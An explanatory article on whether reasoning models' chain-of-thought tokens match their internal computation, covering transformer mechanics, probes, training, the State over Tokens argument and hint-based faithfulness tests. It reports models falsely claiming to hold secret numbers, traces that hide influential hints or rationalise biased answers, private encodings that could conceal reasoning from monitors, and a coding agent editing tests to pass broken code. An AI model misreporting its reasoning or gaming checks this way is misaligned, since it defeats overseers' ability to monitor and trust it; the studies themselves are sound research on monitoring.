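# Whether the words in a model's reasoning match the computation inside it

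## How reasoning tokens are written and read back

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out working before it gives an answer. Asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 (the largest whole number that divides both), such a model might begin with "1071 = 2 × 462 + 147", carry on through two more divisions and only then answer 21. On harder problems the working can be very long: OpenAI tells developers to expect anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of word pieces. The practice began as a prompting trick. In 2022 researchers found that ordinary language models did better on simple logic and mathematics when the prompt contained worked examples, or just an instruction to think step by step. From 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, developers trained models to produce the working unprompted, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong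 Reasons?*

A model's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer, though people read it that way because most of it is in plain English. A model computes with numbers, and the words it produces also serve as input to its next round of computation, which raises the question of whether their ordinary meanings have to match what goes on inside. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens, which are the word pieces considered as input to the model's later computation, from reasoning text, which is the same pieces as an English reader understands them. The whole sequence for one problem is called a trace, or chain of thought.

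### From text to the next token

Tokens are whole words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks, drawn from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model is a mathematical function that takes any sequence of tokens up to a maximum length and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software then draws one token from those probabilities. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) write the function with a subscript θ, which stands for the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

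Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe how a transformer, the design behind most current language models, gets from tokens to probabilities for the next token. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer of the model (GPT-3 had 96) takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in, so the stream after the last layer is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added. A final matrix of weights, the unembedding, converts the stream at the last position into one score per vocabulary token, and these scores are then converted into probabilities.

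Each layer has an MLP, which works on each position separately, and attention, which moves information from one position to another. Without attention, the model could do very little. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which has only the current token to guess the next one from. It can learn only which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Attention works through many heads in parallel. At position i, a head multiplies the stream by three matrices of weights to get a query q(i), a key k(i) and a value v(i). It compares the query at i with the key at every position j up to and including i, and converts the comparisons into positive shares A(i, j) that sum to one. The head then adds to the stream at position i

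O × Σⱼ A(i, j) v(j),

where O is a fourth matrix of weights. Queries and keys settle where the information comes from, while values and O settle what arrives.

### The loop

One pass through the layers yields one token. To get a whole trace, the software runs the model again and again on a growing text. Levy and colleagues write the loop as

S(k+1) = S(k) followed by M(S(k)),

where S(0) is the user's question, S(k) is the text after k steps and M is the model together with its random draw.

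*Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation for developers, uses the divisor problem as a sample request. The sample working has three lines: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 + 0. When S(k) ends in "2 × 462 +", the next pass has to supply the remainder. Attention can bring in information from the positions of 1071, 2 and 462, the layers can combine it, and if this works, the unembedding gives the highest probability to 147. The software appends 147 (one token, for simplicity), and the text is now S(k+1). A few passes later, the model can use the written 147 in the second line. If the model hadn't written 147, a later pass would have had to redo the division and compute the next result within the same fixed number of layers.

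A model can do only as much sequential work in a single pass as its depth allows. Writing tokens lets it do more, because a later pass can use the result of an earlier one, which is why Levy and colleagues call the tokens an external state. How the token 147 affects later passes depends on the weights.

### Weights and activations

The weights are the numbers in the embedding table, the attention matrices, the MLPs and the unembedding. They stay the same across prompts and users. Activations are the numbers the model computes with those weights when it processes a particular input. *Beyond tokens* (2026) uses "activation" for any intermediate output inside a layer, "hidden state" for the output of a complete layer, and "internal states" for both.

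People often ask whether training has fixed a model's weights so that "remainder" works as a word for remainders. The question is reasonable because the weights determine how the model will process every token in every context, but nobody can look up the answer in them. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating all the matrices that touch the residual stream would change their numbers but leave the model's behaviour exactly the same, so a single entry in the stream has no meaning of its own. Their reverse engineering covered toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. Researchers who want to know how a full-sized model treats a word therefore mostly run it on chosen texts and examine the activations to see how it interprets the word there. Each result covers only the texts they tried, and any conclusion about the weights is a generalisation from those texts.

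Researchers mostly use two tools for this work, probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from activations, such as whether the coming answer will be correct. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) lists several examples of probes used to predict correctness. If a probe succeeds on new cases, the information is present in the activations, although the model may never use it. In an intervention, researchers change a token or an internal state and observe what happens to the output. One common form is activation patching, which replaces a state with the corresponding one from another run. This can show that the state matters without showing what it contains.

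### What earlier positions keep

If implemented literally, the loop would reprocess the entire text for every new token. Real systems avoid this by storing the keys and values of every position at every layer in a key-value cache, or KV cache. This shortcut is exact because no position attends to anything after it, so a later token cannot alter an earlier state. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states this property formally as causal prefix invariance. Anyone with the full token sequence and the weights could rebuild the cache from scratch.

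The cache therefore cannot store a hidden choice. In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) played five games against ChatGPT's voice mode in which it had to pick a five-digit number and score guesses at it. In every game it claimed to have picked a number, but its scores contradicted one another. They argue that randomness enters the computation only through the token that the software draws, so a number that the model never wrote down was never fixed anywhere.

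A quantity that the model computes from the text can be held in the stored states of a position whose words do not mention it. *MEMENTO* (2026) tested this directly with models trained to split their reasoning into blocks, write a short summary after each block, and then continue with the block removed. The summary's keys and values, computed while the block was still there, remained in the cache. When the researchers kept the wording of each summary but recomputed the cache from the question and the summaries alone, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. Some of that drop may come from giving the model states unlike those it had trained with, but a second experiment shows that the stored states did hold information from the block. The researchers planted a random five-digit passcode in a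 block and trained a probe to recover it from the stored states of the summary that followed. The probe got 60–70% of the digits right, compared with 10% for guessing, even though the summary's text had nothing to do with the passcode. On a summary written before the passcode appeared, the probe did no better than chance.

The cache can still be recomputed, because running the model over the complete text, including the removed block, would reproduce the same states. The content comes from tokens elsewhere in the sequence, so a reader who looks only at the summary cannot see it.

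Wu and Shomali (2026) found in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address* that later steps make only limited use of information that the cache stores but the text doesn't state. They gave models descriptions of what several boxes held, followed by a line such as "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B", which names no item. Then they blocked all access to the descriptions and asked what was in a box. The unmodified models answered at most 6% of these questions. After the researchers trained a small add-on that changed how the models read the cache but not what was stored in it, the models answered between 75% and 100%. So the cache already held the items, but the unmodified models could rarely retrieve them.

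It used a kind of address instead. In a version with code, the researchers replaced the stored states of the line a = b + 1 with those of a = c + 1. The visible text still showed b, but the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B answered with c plus one in 64% of cases, against 1% without the swap. These were short artificial prompts, not reasoning traces. Still, the cache works the same way at every position, so a line like "462 = 3 × 147 + 21" may pass on more information to later steps than its text contains, or different information.

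Deleting reasoning has a similar effect in everyday use. For models older than GPT-5.6, OpenAI by default left reasoning from earlier turns out of the next one. The earlier answers stay in the conversation, but the model's internal states at those answers no longer draw on the reasoning that led to them.

### Three stages of training

Models learn to write a trace during training, which usually has three stages, each with its own standard for the trace.

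Pretraining runs the model over a large amount of mostly human text and adjusts the weights to make each actual next token more probable. This trains the model to continue written reasoning the way a person would.

Supervised fine-tuning applies the same token-by-token objective to selected examples, so it rewards the model for reproducing them. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes how developers generated many candidate traces, kept those that scored well on the task and cleaned up the rest of the data, to teach the model a pattern of thinking between actions. *MEMENTO* reports using one collection of traces to fine-tune models from the Qwen, Phi and Olmo families. Those traces could hardly have described the particular computation inside each model.

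Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, comes last. The model writes a trace and an answer, and a program checks the answer. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical case: the developers chose only problems with an unambiguous automatic check, and so needed no second model to act as judge. As Grünefeld and colleagues note, the explicit reward is for a correct answer and not for valid reasoning. The trace changes all the same, because the update reaches every token in it. In the method that the *MEMENTO* researchers used, each token contributes a term of the form

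−w × A × log p(token | everything before it),

where p is the model's probability for the token and w is a correction factor that keeps the steps small. A measures how well the attempt did compared with other attempts at the same problem. A successful attempt has a positive A, and training then pushes up the probability of all its tokens, whether a given sentence was true, false or idle. No part of the formula refers to meaning.

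Training can change any feature of the reasoning that the reward doesn't cover. With accuracy as the only reward, the *MEMENTO* model began to write fewer and longer blocks, which defeated the purpose of summarising them, until the researchers limited each block to 7,000 tokens. Whether the language itself can drift in the same way is a separate question about training. The researchers also applied a small penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model, which discourages such changes.

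Some developers reward the reasoning trace itself. For open-ended tasks where no program can verify the answer, *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) scores the trace against a checklist made for each sample. The score depends on the trace's content, not on whether that content matches the model's activations.

### Why people read traces, and what they get to see

Unlike an answer alone, a trace seems to show how the model reached its answer, and Levy and colleagues observe that this helps to build trust. Users can also check steps in the trace, such as 1071 − 2 × 462 = 147, whatever happened inside the model. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that people respond to language in a very anthropomorphizing way, and fluent working that ends in the right answer encourages that response.

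Readers often don't see the trace itself, though. Anthropic never returns the raw chain of thought to developers. They can get a summary written by a different model, but on recent models it is off by default. OpenAI bills for reasoning tokens without showing them and provides summaries on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* also offers summaries of the model's raw thoughts. When an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, in May 2026, the company released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. If such a summary doesn't match the computation, the summariser may have introduced the mismatch.

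Models with downloadable weights are the main exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the complete trace of its open-weight models. Outside researchers can compare the exact tokens from open-weight models with the activations that produced them. For hosted models, only the companies and people they give access to can do this.

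## What a reasoning token means to a reader and to the model

Someone who reads "1071 = 2 × 462 + 147" in a trace will usually assume that the model has found a remainder of 147 and will use it in the next step. People who ask whether the words match the model's computation may mean any of several things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

The *encoding condition* holds when the model's activations carry the content of the words it writes. For the line above, the activations must differ depending on whether the remainder is 147 or another number. A model can meet this condition trivially, because the written token becomes an input and a probe can usually recover an input from the activations. The condition matters more when the words refer to something beyond themselves, such as a choice the model supposedly made.

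The *use condition* holds when the model's later computation uses the words according to their ordinary meaning. If a researcher changes 147 to 148, the next line should become 462 = 3 × 148 + 18. If the next line changes in some other way, that shows only that the token affects the output.

The *report condition* holds when the trace gives the factors and steps that produced the answer. Most researchers call this faithfulness, though they don't all define the word the same way.

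Each of these relations can hold on one prompt and fail on another. A relation is *stable* if it holds across contexts, models and checkpoints (the versions of a model that developers save during training). If researchers establish that a model uses the word "remainder" in the ordinary way, they have to check again after further training unless they have some reason to think the relation is stable.

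The encoding and use conditions have counterparts in philosophy. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes two principles found in most theories of how mental states come to be about something. Under the information principle, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, so a neuron that fires in response to edges represents edges. Under the use principle, a state represents X if it drives later processing and behaviour directed at X. The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts like addition, and the use principle leaves many cases undecided, so theorists increasingly appeal to both. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Harding's criteria, which require that a system use the information to perform a particular task. It raises an objection about stability,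 that tying representation to one task makes the finding less general.

### Cases where the conditions come apart

A model can encode information that doesn't help with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only examples whose main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it couldn't help with the task. A probe could still identify tense from one network's representations with 83% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and did no better on a similar network trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, since the probe's accuracy was only 61% on a network of the same design that started from random vectors.

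Larger language models show the same gap. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to pick a value from about 50 candidates. When it picked the wrong one, a probe on the final layer recovered the right value 74% of the time. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that reads truth from the activations of Gemma-2-9B and split those activations into thousands of features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

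A model can also say it has done something that it hasn't done. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. After the reply "I've thought of an integer", they asked in separate runs whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 runs for each. A model that had picked a number would answer yes to exactly one of the ten questions, so its probabilities of answering yes would add up to 1, even if it picked some numbers more often than others. Seven of the models never answered yes, so their sum was 0. DeepSeek-R1's sum was 0.64. One version of GPT-4o came close to 1, but this seems to have been a coincidence, because its sum was 2.18 with numbers up to 3 and 0.08 with numbers up to 20. These replies were chat messages, not reasoning traces,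 but a model generates both in the same way.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) includes a similar exchange with GPT-5.1. The model announced that it was thinking of a secret word, drew five blanks and ruled out the letter A. When the user paused the game and asked for complete honesty, it answered that it had no word stored anywhere and that the announcement had been role-play. The announcement fails the encoding condition, even though the model then acted on the words' ordinary meaning by hosting the game.

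GPT-5.1's admission describes the earlier turn correctly, since a word that the model never wrote down was never fixed. But the model wrote the admission after that turn, so it couldn't have helped produce the turn. The model may also have drawn on general descriptions of language models in its training data, without any access to what it had done. A true report therefore doesn't show that its words took part in the process they describe.

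A model can also use intermediate results that explain very little to a reader. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, to multiply large numbers in written steps. They then removed everything from the training traces except numbers and symbols, which left a reader with partial results but no statement of the method connecting them. The model did as well as before or better, and it was using the numbers. When the researchers changed a carry from 2 to 4 in the working for 8493 × 7, the model wrote 59471, the result that follows from the altered carry, instead of the correct 59451.

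The model didn't use every number it wrote, either. In one problem, it wrote out, digit by digit, the multiplication of 7967 by 1. Changing a carry there from 0 to 9 altered the next digit but not the result of the step. Zhu and colleagues think the model had learned a shortcut and copied 7967. A reader would still have taken the digit-by-digit working for the source of the result.

### The State over Tokens argument

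Levy and colleagues explain why a text can be useful to a model without being a good account of what the model did. They ask the reader to imagine being in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the reader's memory resets to what it was on arrival. In each interval, the reader can read the board, think, and add one word.

You might do several sums in your head and write down only the result, so the board wouldn't show all your work. You might also develop a private shorthand. In Levy and colleagues' blog version of the argument, an observer reads "CHECK" on the board as "check the previous step", but the person in the room uses it to mark the place to resume after verifying some results.

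The argument itself has four premises:

1. Only the tokens carry information from one step of generation to the next.
2. The tokens so far therefore determine what the next step has to work with.
3. How the model writes a result into tokens, and how it reads the result back, depends on the model.
4. Training that rewards only the final answer requires nothing of the reasoning tokens except that they help to produce it.

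Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning tokens are best understood as state, which in computer science means the information a process needs to continue. Many different computations can produce the same state, so a reader can't tell from the state alone which one produced it. State can also be partial, since most of what happens in a step need not be written down, and only the process that wrote it has to be able to read it.

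The premises about what the tokens carry follow from how the software runs a model, as the previous section described. The premise about reading and writing is also true, but a model could still read English much as people do, since people wrote most of the text that shaped its weights. The premise about training leaves out pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, which train the model on the wording of the reasoning. Together, the premises show that the tokens might not mean to the model what they ordinarily mean to a reader. At one point Levy and colleagues make the stronger claim that the model interprets the tokens by "an alternative semantic system", which the argument doesn't establish.

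### The Catalan numbers, plain and shifted by ten

To show that a reader and a process can interpret the same symbols differently, Levy and colleagues replace the language model with a simple function that computes the Catalan numbers. These numbers turn up in many counting problems. There are five ways to bracket a product of four factors, for example, and 5 is a Catalan number. The rule is

C(0) = 1, and C(n) = Σ C(i) × C(n − 1 − i), with i running from 0 to n − 1.

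Each number depends on all the earlier ones. The function receives the request for the sixth number together with the numbers found so far, computes the next one and appends it. After six calls the sequence reads 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The last step is

42 = 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1.

The function needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to get to 42, but few people would call that list an explanation of how it got there. None of the multiplications or additions appears in it. The list may not even contain every intermediate result. A different function could compute two numbers per call and write down only the second, which would leave 1, 5, 42 on the page. (Levy and colleagues give the written values as 1, 2, 5, which doesn't fit their description.)

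In the shifted version, the function subtracts ten from every number it reads, applies the rule, and adds ten to the result before writing it down.

| Call | Numbers after subtracting ten | Result of the rule | Number written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 2 | 5 | 15 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 2, 5 | 14 | 24 |
| 6 | 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 | 42 | 52 |

At the end, the function subtracts ten once more and returns 42, the right answer. The page shows 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, so a reader who takes those numbers literally will be wrong about every intermediate result. Any recoding that the function can reverse would work as well as adding ten, including one that no reader could guess.

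The example also shows how a researcher has to test the use condition. Suppose someone changes the written 24 to 25. The shifted function reads 15 instead of 14, writes 54 and returns 44. Changing 14 to 15 in the plain version also gives 44, so a researcher who checks only whether the answer changes can't tell the two versions apart. The researcher also has to compare the answer with what the ordinary meaning of the numbers predicts. Applying the rule to 11, 11, 12, 15 and 25 as written gives 1024, while the shifted function returns 44.

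So a process can use a private code and still give correct answers. The example can't show that language models do this, because Levy and colleagues put the code in by hand. In their blog post, they suggest how a person in the whiteboard room might come to use such a code. Perhaps the number on the door was 11, or the instructions prohibited writing the true sequence on the board. These are hypothetical explanations, offered without evidence that training produces such a code.

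The paper also gives a reason to expect the opposite. Pretraining on a huge amount of human language may incline models to reason in ways that agree with what the words mean. An elaborate code would go against the patterns in that text, or would require extra computation that pretraining discourages. If this hypothesis is right, models have at least a bias towards representing state in a way that reflects their internal computation, but the paper leaves the question open.

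When Zhu and colleagues altered a carry in their multiplication model, which was trained on digits, it produced the result that ordinary arithmetic predicts. So for that number, the model was using the digits in their usual sense, not as a private code. The researchers also trained a version that represented each intermediate result with a single vector instead of a row of digits, and its accuracy on multiplication was almost identical. A model can evidently learn another notation when its training supplies one.

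A private code should also be hard for other models to read. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave five models the same trace and measured how often they reached the same answer. They first had another model remove any explicit statement of the answer. On a set of medical calculations, agreement rose from a baseline of 25% to 66%. The models also agreed on wrong answers, which suggests they were following the trace and not just solving the problem independently.

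Reinforcement learning didn't make the traces more private in this experiment. After Pal and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model with rewards for correct answers, agreement among other models reading its traces rose from 11% to 39%, although those models' average accuracy stayed at about 30%. For a small Llama model, both agreement and accuracy rose.

The result is limited evidence of stability across models. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) points out that a trace may help another model because it contains the answer, because it offers partial reasoning to continue from, or because of what the second model can already do. Even with the final answer removed, the last line of a medical calculation may leave little to work out. Also, at least three of the five models come from the Qwen family, and related models could share a convention that people don't.

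Levy and colleagues also argue that, even if models do favour ordinary meaning, the same tokens would have to both drive the next step of the computation and describe the computation to a reader. The best text for one purpose may not be the best for the other. Text that stores state efficiently might be redundant or opaque to people, while a tidy English account might leave out something the next step needs.

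### Traces as text that comes already interpreted

Chalmers starts from what people want to know about an AI system, which he says is its propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge is large", and an attitude is a relation to it, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or thinking it 25% likely. Propositional interpretability aims to explain a system's behaviour and mechanisms in terms of these attitudes.

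A list of the concepts active inside a model isn't enough to work out what the model is thinking. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even the whole proposition isn't enough, because the model might hold it as a goal, a belief about the world or a supposition to reason from. A sentence in a trace can be ambiguous in the same way. For example, "The remainder is 147" could be a conclusion, a guess or an assumption that the model is about to test.

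Chalmers also distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which a system keeps even when they are inactive. For example, people believe that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. He suggests that in a neural network, activations encode the occurrent attitudes and weights encode the dispositional ones. A trace could at best record what was active on one occasion.

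His long-term goal is a thought log, a system that takes the computational facts about a model and lists its most relevant attitudes over time. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. He doesn't think this requires settling whether AI systems have minds, because he proposes to use "attitudes" in a broad sense, in which even a thermostat has a goal and a representation of the temperature.

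Chains of thought look attractive because they are already in sentences, which sometimes state goals and probabilities. Chalmers therefore calls them in a sense "pre-interpreted", and in the best case they could serve as a thought log with no further work. To use a probe, by contrast, researchers have to decide in advance which proposition to look for, and they need examples where they know whether it is true.

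He then gives three reasons why it usually can't. First, chains of thought are often unfaithful, meaning they reflect the internal process inaccurately. Second, they are probably very incomplete. Third, they can play this role only for systems that use them to reason. If a model answers in a single pass and a user asks for its chain of thought afterwards, that text played no part in producing the answer, as with GPT-5.1's admission about Hangman.

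The example of the shifted Catalan numbers suggests a more basic problem with calling reasoning text "pre-interpreted". The reader supplies the interpretation, which saves work only if the model uses the words in the same way. To check this, researchers need the probes and interventions that the text was supposed to replace.

### The case against calling the tokens thoughts

Kambhampati and his group at Arizona State University think people should stop looking for such an interpretation. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) use the neutral terms "intermediate tokens" and "derivational trace". They think treating the tokens as thinking is wishful, has little concrete evidence behind it, gives users false confidence and may lead researchers into fruitless work.

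Kambhampati and colleagues' best-known example is the "aha moment". DeepSeek's developers reported that their model R1 wrote "aha" partway through its reasoning, as if it had suddenly realised something. A person's "aha" can mark a sudden change in their internal state. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a language model has no such state to change, and that the forward pass after "aha" differs from the one before only because the text is one token longer.

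They also cite evidence that a trace's usefulness for training need not depend on its meaning. In their group's maze experiments, models learned to solve problems from traces that belonged to different problems. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, a study of question answering, Bhambri and Biswas (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on R1's raw traces, on summaries of them, on explanations written afterwards, and on traces that an algorithm had generated and could verify. The models trained on raw traces performed best, but human participants rated those traces the least interpretable.

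Kambhampati and colleagues worry that reasoning traces can lead people to trust wrong answers. They describe an experiment in which people who couldn't check a solution themselves saw either the answer alone or the answer with its trace or a summary. Those who saw the extra text were more likely to accept wrong answers. They would like users to rely on checking the solution, and would let developers train the tokens purely for accuracy, even if the tokens stopped looking like language.

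As an alternative to thoughts, they propose treating the tokens as additions to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. For a task T, an addition A is useful if

P(correct answer | T with A) > P(correct answer | T).

A doesn't have to make sense to a person to meet this condition. Strings of apparent nonsense can get a model to ignore its safety training, so unreadable text can have strong effects. In his interview with Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compared the process to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory.

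The position is more moderate than its slogan, because Kambhampati and colleagues accept that the tokens can have interpretable meaning and deny only that they must. They say that when the meaning fits, it may be a fortunate coincidence, because similar reasoning appeared in the training data. They limit the claim to what end users can read from the tokens, and exclude the commands a model sends to outside tools, which those tools must be able to interpret.

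Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects this view and told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". A narrower claim is enough to answer Kambhampati and colleagues. Much of their evidence concerns whether a trace is a valid derivation of the answer, and a model can use words in their ordinary sense without producing a valid derivation. When Zhu and colleagues altered the carry, the trace became invalid, but the model still followed the altered number. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) notes that training on outcomes encourages traces that help produce correct answers but does not make them valid derivations. Such a trace could help because the model reads it as English and arithmetic.

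Bhambri and Biswas's result leaves the use condition open for a similar reason. They measured which traces make good training material and which ones people find easy to read. A long, meandering trace can be tiring to read even if the model uses the words in the ordinary way.

The argument about "aha" also concludes too much from the fact that the model adds only one token. Each pass produces activations, and these may well differ between a text that contains an unnoticed mistake and one that doesn't, even though the model keeps nothing between passes that it couldn't recompute from the text. Researchers can use probes and interventions to test whether "aha" tends to follow such a difference.

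Some evidence suggests that the content of a trace matters more than its length. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared wordy and concise traces across 25 models and found almost no difference in accuracy for most of the reasoning models. This counts against the idea that traces help mainly by giving the model more tokens to compute with, but it doesn't rule out a private code, which would also be a kind of content.

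The reply is strongest for numbers. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that when models had to extract the answer from finished traces, removing all the natural language lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, but the numbers and the stated answer were indispensable. The carry that Zhu and colleagues altered was also a number. Neither experiment shows that a model uses "wait" or "I need to reconsider this approach" as a reader would understand them.

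## Faithfulness, and what it is often confused with

A model may use every written number in the ordinary way and still leave out of its trace whatever decided its answer. The trace would then fail the report condition and count as unfaithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They were writing about explanations of all kinds, before reasoning models existed. They pointed out that the definition leaves open what a model's reasoning process is and how to compare two such processes, since nobody had a standard account of either.

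Jacovi and Goldberg also proposed asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. They thought it unproductive to ask only whether an explanation is faithful, because critics can always find a counterexample. An explanation simplifies the computation behind a decision, so it loses information, and on some inputs it is bound to diverge from what the model did.

### Plausible, legible, complete, monitorable

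*Plausibility* is how convincing people find an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who consults a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it. People can't rate faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation may also be entirely faithful but unconvincing. For example, a model might write "I chose C because the prompt gives C as the answer key", which gives readers no reason to think C is right.

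An explanation can be useful without being faithful. In another of their examples, a program highlights the words that supposedly mattered to its decision. It highlights random content words when the decision is right and random punctuation when the decision is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this program because its explanations look better when it is right, but the highlighting doesn't reflect how the program decided.

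*Legibility* is how easily people can read and follow a text. In Zhu and colleagues' multiplication experiment, the working for 7967 × 1 was easy to follow but probably made no difference to the result. The traces without words were hard to follow, but the model used numbers recorded in them.

*Completeness* is the extent to which a trace includes everything that contributed to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample trace that calculates the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, using Pythagoras' theorem to find the third side, 13 cm. If the model also recognised the 5-12-13 triangle from its training data, and both routes contributed to the answer, the trace is accurate but incomplete. If the theorem contributed nothing, the trace gives a false account of how the model reached the answer.

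*Monitorability* is how well a reader of the trace can detect what they are looking for, such as a plan to cheat. If a coding agent writes that it will edit the tests so that its broken program passes, a monitor can catch this even if the rest of the trace misdescribes how the agent made the edit. Conversely, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Meek and colleagues showed that models can appear faithful but still be hard to monitor because they leave out key factors.

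### The hint test

Researchers can't observe a model's whole reasoning process, so the most common test of faithfulness adds a single factor to the prompt and measures its influence. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, and keep only the cases where the model switches to that answer. They check whether the trace in each of these cases acknowledges the hint. If 100 answers switch and 25 of the traces acknowledge the hint, the disclosure rate is 25%.

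*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which reasoned step by step only because the prompt asked them to. In one version, the researchers rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always (A). In another, the user said they thought a certain answer was right. Across 13 tasks, accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

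In some of these explanations, the model left out the hint and also changed its reasons to fit its answer. When asked whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was a plausible sentence, Claude 1.0 normally wrote that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer. When it first saw examples whose answer was always (A), and option (A) for this question was "implausible", it wrote that the phrase was not common in soccer and probably referred to American football or golf. In a test of social bias, GPT-3.5 read about a Black man and a White woman, one fidgeting with their pockets and the other asking about prices, and had to decide who was trying to buy drugs. It chose the man, saying that he was asking about prices. With the two behaviours swapped, it chose him again, saying that he was fidgeting.

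In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the test to models trained to reason. They added six types of hint to exam-style questions from MMLU and GPQA. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning made models use hints more often, the models still mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

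Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and more explicit versions of the six hints. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs with a written hint. The disclosure rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did little to predict it. The type of hint mattered a great deal:

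| What the hint claimed about the suggested answer | Disclosure rate, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Disclosure rate, keyword search and three other models |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself gave it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt list it as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grading system expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
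| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth hint, which always put the suggested answer in position (A), changed too few answers to compare.

The two columns describe the same traces. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, attributes the gap to what each method counts as disclosure. The keyword search counts any trace that mentions the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model relied on the professor's opinion. For that hint, 883 traces passed only the keyword method and 2 passed only Sonnet. Rankings also depend on the method, and Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models on one and seventh on the other. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% or 74.8% depending on the method, compared with 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues, which used different hints, another judging prompt and possibly an older version of the model.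 Comparing disclosure rates from different studies therefore makes little sense.

Sonnet's stricter standard isn't necessarily more accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg's point about human readers also applies to Sonnet, because a judge that sees only the trace can check whether the text presents the hint as a reason, but not whether the hint was actually a reason for the answer.

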